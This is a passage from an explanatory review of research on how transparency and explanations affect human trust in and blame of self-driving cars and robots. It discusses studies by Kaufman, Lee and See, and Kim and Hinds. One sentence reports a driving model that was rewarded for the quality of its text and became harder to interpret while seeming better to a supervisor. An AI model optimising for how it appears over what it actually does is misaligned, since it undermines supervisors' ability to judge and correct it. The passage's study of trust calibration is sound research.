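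The group labels need some caution. For the group that was supposedly quick to lose trust, the published values of B are negative, which means the model predicts slightly less trust when performance is better. Williams and colleagues grouped people by A alone, so the groups reflect how long trust lasts more than what people were reacting to. Participants also saw no explanations. The study still shows why an average can mislead, since a display that restores the trust of most supervisors may leave a third of them wary for much longer.

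People who readily trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

Williams and colleagues want software to estimate a supervisor's trust during operation and adjust it to an appropriate level. This could be useful if the software has accurate information about the agent's current reliability. In the traffic cone case, it would have lacked that information and encouraged the driver to trust a mistaken decision.

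### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the driving. They made simulated videos of a self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a driver cutting in. Each of 232 people watched nine situations, three times each. The car drove identically and correctly every time, and only the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it announced one of the following:

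- that it was braking for a pedestrian, which was accurate,
- that it was braking for a cyclist, which gave the wrong reason, or
- that it was merging right because of a cyclist, which got both the action and the reason wrong.

| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, from 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
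| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability, from 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the three versions were highly significant. The result in the last row surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. Confidence fell by almost another half point where the false action would have caused an accident if the car had carried it out.

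Whether people were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. If it is causally faithful, the mistaken "cyclist" means that the car has misread the scene and is acting on that error, so a driver should worry even though the car braked correctly this time. If the explanation is post hoc, the error may lie only in the component that generates the explanation. The viewers did not know which kind they were getting, and drivers of real cars with such displays often won't either. Frequent errors from a separate explainer could therefore make people reject a good planner.

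The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Participants saw the same scene with a right and a wrong explanation, which invites comparison. Their average age was 23.6, and many were students taking part for course credit. They rated what they would prefer but never had a chance to take over. Everyone received an explanation, so the results can't show whether even an accurate one increases trust compared with no explanation.

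Kaufman and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which Cabitza and colleagues found that people without expertise tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believed the system anyway. The most likely reason for the conflict is that anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist by looking at the road, but a person without medical training can't check an explanation of a diagnosis. A supervisor may be in either position. The driver at the cone could see that no vehicle had stopped there, but an operator on shore can't see what an underwater vehicle has registered.

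An accurate explanation doesn't make up for bad driving either. Kaufman and colleagues describe earlier work in which trust was hard to build when the vehicle performed poorly, even with explanations meant to build it. This is reassuring because it suggests that explanations don't easily persuade people to overlook faults they can see, though silent failures are a harder case.

A fuller display often has only a modest effect on trust when everything works. In *Information vs situation* (2025), researchers at Uppsala University showed 206 drivers two illustrated stories. In one, a self-driving car braked hard when another car cut in on a motorway. In the other, it slowed down on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Half the drivers saw only a navigation map and the car's speed, and the others saw all the data the car was using and what it planned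 to do.

The fuller display raised trust slightly, mostly after something unexpected happened. But when participants chose how much control to leave to the car, the display made a difference in only one of the six scenes, where the car slowed down for the hidden school. It arguably should have mattered there, since the car had a good reason that the driver could not see. In the motorway story, people trusted the car with the fuller display more but gave it no more control. Researchers would have expected more reliance if they had measured only trust, and would have concluded that the display had almost no effect if they had measured only control.

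The car made no mistakes in either story, so the study can't show whether the same large amount of data would have kept people trusting a car that slowed down for a school that wasn't there.

### What the agent seems able to do

People can trust a competent agent too little because they doubt its willingness to do the task. The firefighting robot could put out fires just as well after its refusal as before. Players who later got a reason for the refusal rated the robot's integrity and teamwork higher than they had before the game, while players who got no reason rated both lower. Webb and colleagues also cite work by Xie and colleagues in which people judged both a robot's ability and its intentions when deciding whether to give it a task. Their overall trust in the robot did not fully predict their choice.

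A display can correct a judgement of competence in a way that watching cannot. On the test track, the driver's belief rested on what Lee and See call performance alone, and the low cyclist reading corrected it with information about process. The correction applied to only one function, so the driver had no reason to think less of the car's lane keeping.

The same display can also make an agent look more intelligent than it is. Some of the people who saw R5's plan were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, and the Minecraft players rated the helper with the visible decision tree as more intelligent, although neither machine had gained any ability. Fluent text is likely to strengthen this effect. When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its text, the model became harder to interpret, but a supervisor who judged it by that text would have rated it more highly.

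Supervisors also compare the agent's competence with their own. Lee and See list the operator's self-confidence, along with trust, among the influences on reliance. Kaufman and colleagues found that people were less willing to leave the driving to the car in situations they rated as more harmful, but more willing in situations they rated as more difficult. This is possibly because a person who finds a manoeuvre hard may think the car would do at least as well. Ratings of harm and difficulty were closely related (r = 0.69), so their effects are hard to separate.

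The purpose of judging a robot's competence depends on the robot. Wortham and Theodorou reviewed earlier research and found that the relationship between transparency, trust and usefulness is complex, especially outside industry. Someone supervising a truck most needs to know its limits. A home robot may also have to be engaging, and Wortham and Theodorou argue that people can enjoy such a robot while clearly seeing that it is a machine.

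General questions such as "How intelligent is it?" are poor ways to detect any of this. It would be better for researchers to ask for a number they can check, such as how many times in ten encounters the planner would avoid a cyclist without the backup system. Before seeing the display, the driver might have answered ten, when the correct answer was close to zero.

### Who gets the blame

After an accident, people also have to divide responsibility among the agent, its supervisor and its makers. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and the blame. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other people involved less, but did not blame the robot less.

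Later studies also suggest that people blame a machine more when it is more autonomous. In an experiment described by NC State News, participants usually blamed the robot for an error when told it was autonomous and a person was only monitoring it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) gave 347 people a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more participants shifted blame to it from its human user. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found across three studies with 628 participants that when a person and a machine both contributed to harm, more blame for one was associated with less blame for the other.

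The effect of explanation has less support. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies of harm caused by AI systems, in which a system's explainability made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developer or its user. People's views of machines in general mattered more to how much they blamed the system. Participants who mentioned the developer or the user when justifying their answer blamed the system less. These results weaken Kim and Hinds' finding but do not refute it, because participants judged a written story instead of a robot that had just explained itself to them.

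None of these experiments tested how a display affects the blame a safety driver receives after a crash, which is the question that matters most to the driver. If the dashboard had shown a cyclist reading below 1% and the car had hit the rider, an observer might blame the planner, because the display exposed its fault, or might equally blame the driver, who had the warning on the screen and did not act on it. The warning might have been nearly worthless, as the cyclist reading was, but that is hard to appreciate after an accident. Companies could then use a display to shift responsibility onto supervisors without making their job any easier.

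### Does transparency calibrate trust or persuade?

The case for calibration is that people respond to what an explanation contains, not only to being given one. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, viewers' ratings fell as the car's statements got worse. In three of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, as display B does.

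*Information vs situation* summarises a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred one kind of message from the car but drove most safely with another. The car braked automatically. Hearing only what it was doing ("The car is braking") led to poor driving. Hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") led to better driving, and drivers liked it best. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

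One reason to think explanations work by persuasion is that people often can't check what they are told. Players forgave the firefighting robot because of an evacuation they never saw, and Cabitza and colleagues' participants believed explanations that were wrong. An explanation's form can matter as well as its content. Winikoff's readers trusted a robot more after a short explanation than after a long one, though the robot had done the same thing. In Entin and Entin's experiment, the most transparent software gave the worst results when it was unreliable.

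Both effects are real, and which one occurs seems to depend mainly on whether the supervisor has independent evidence to check the explanation against, such as a view of the road. More detailed explanations also don't reliably increase trust. *Information vs situation* also cites Ha and colleagues, who found that at low perceived risk people trusted a car more when it gave a detailed explanation than when it gave none, while at high perceived risk they trusted it more when it gave none.

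An experiment could tell the two effects apart if it

- recorded how often people accept right actions and how often they accept wrong ones, as in the example of the 100 decisions,
- included an agent that makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice,
- varied the accuracy of the explanation independently of the quality of the action,
- gave one group an explanation that sounds plausible but contains no useful information, and
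- asked about trust separately for each function, and again after failures.

The fourth measure uses an empty explanation as a placebo. If the empty explanation raises acceptance as much as a real one, the real one is persuading people. If only the real one widens the gap in acceptance between right and wrong actions, it is helping them judge. Kaufman and colleagues carried out half of the third measure by pairing correct driving with right and wrong explanations. They did not test bad driving with a convincing but false explanation, which is the more dangerous case.

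The research on CW-Net does not yet fill this gap. The participant studies by Kenny and colleagues concern mental models, predictions and situation awareness. They asked people how confident they were in their own predictions, which is different from trusting the car, because a person can be confident that a car will make a mistake. MIT News mentions "appropriate trust" only as something the technique might build in the longer term, and Tomov's account gives no results on trust.

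The safety driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds after noticing the display's cyclist reading. This is the closest thing to a finding about reliance, but it comes from one driver, with no comparison runs without the display. A proper test could compare drivers on the same closed track, some with the concept readings and others with a display of speed and steering. The car would make both sound and faulty decisions, with a backup system in place, and the researchers would record which ones each driver stopped.
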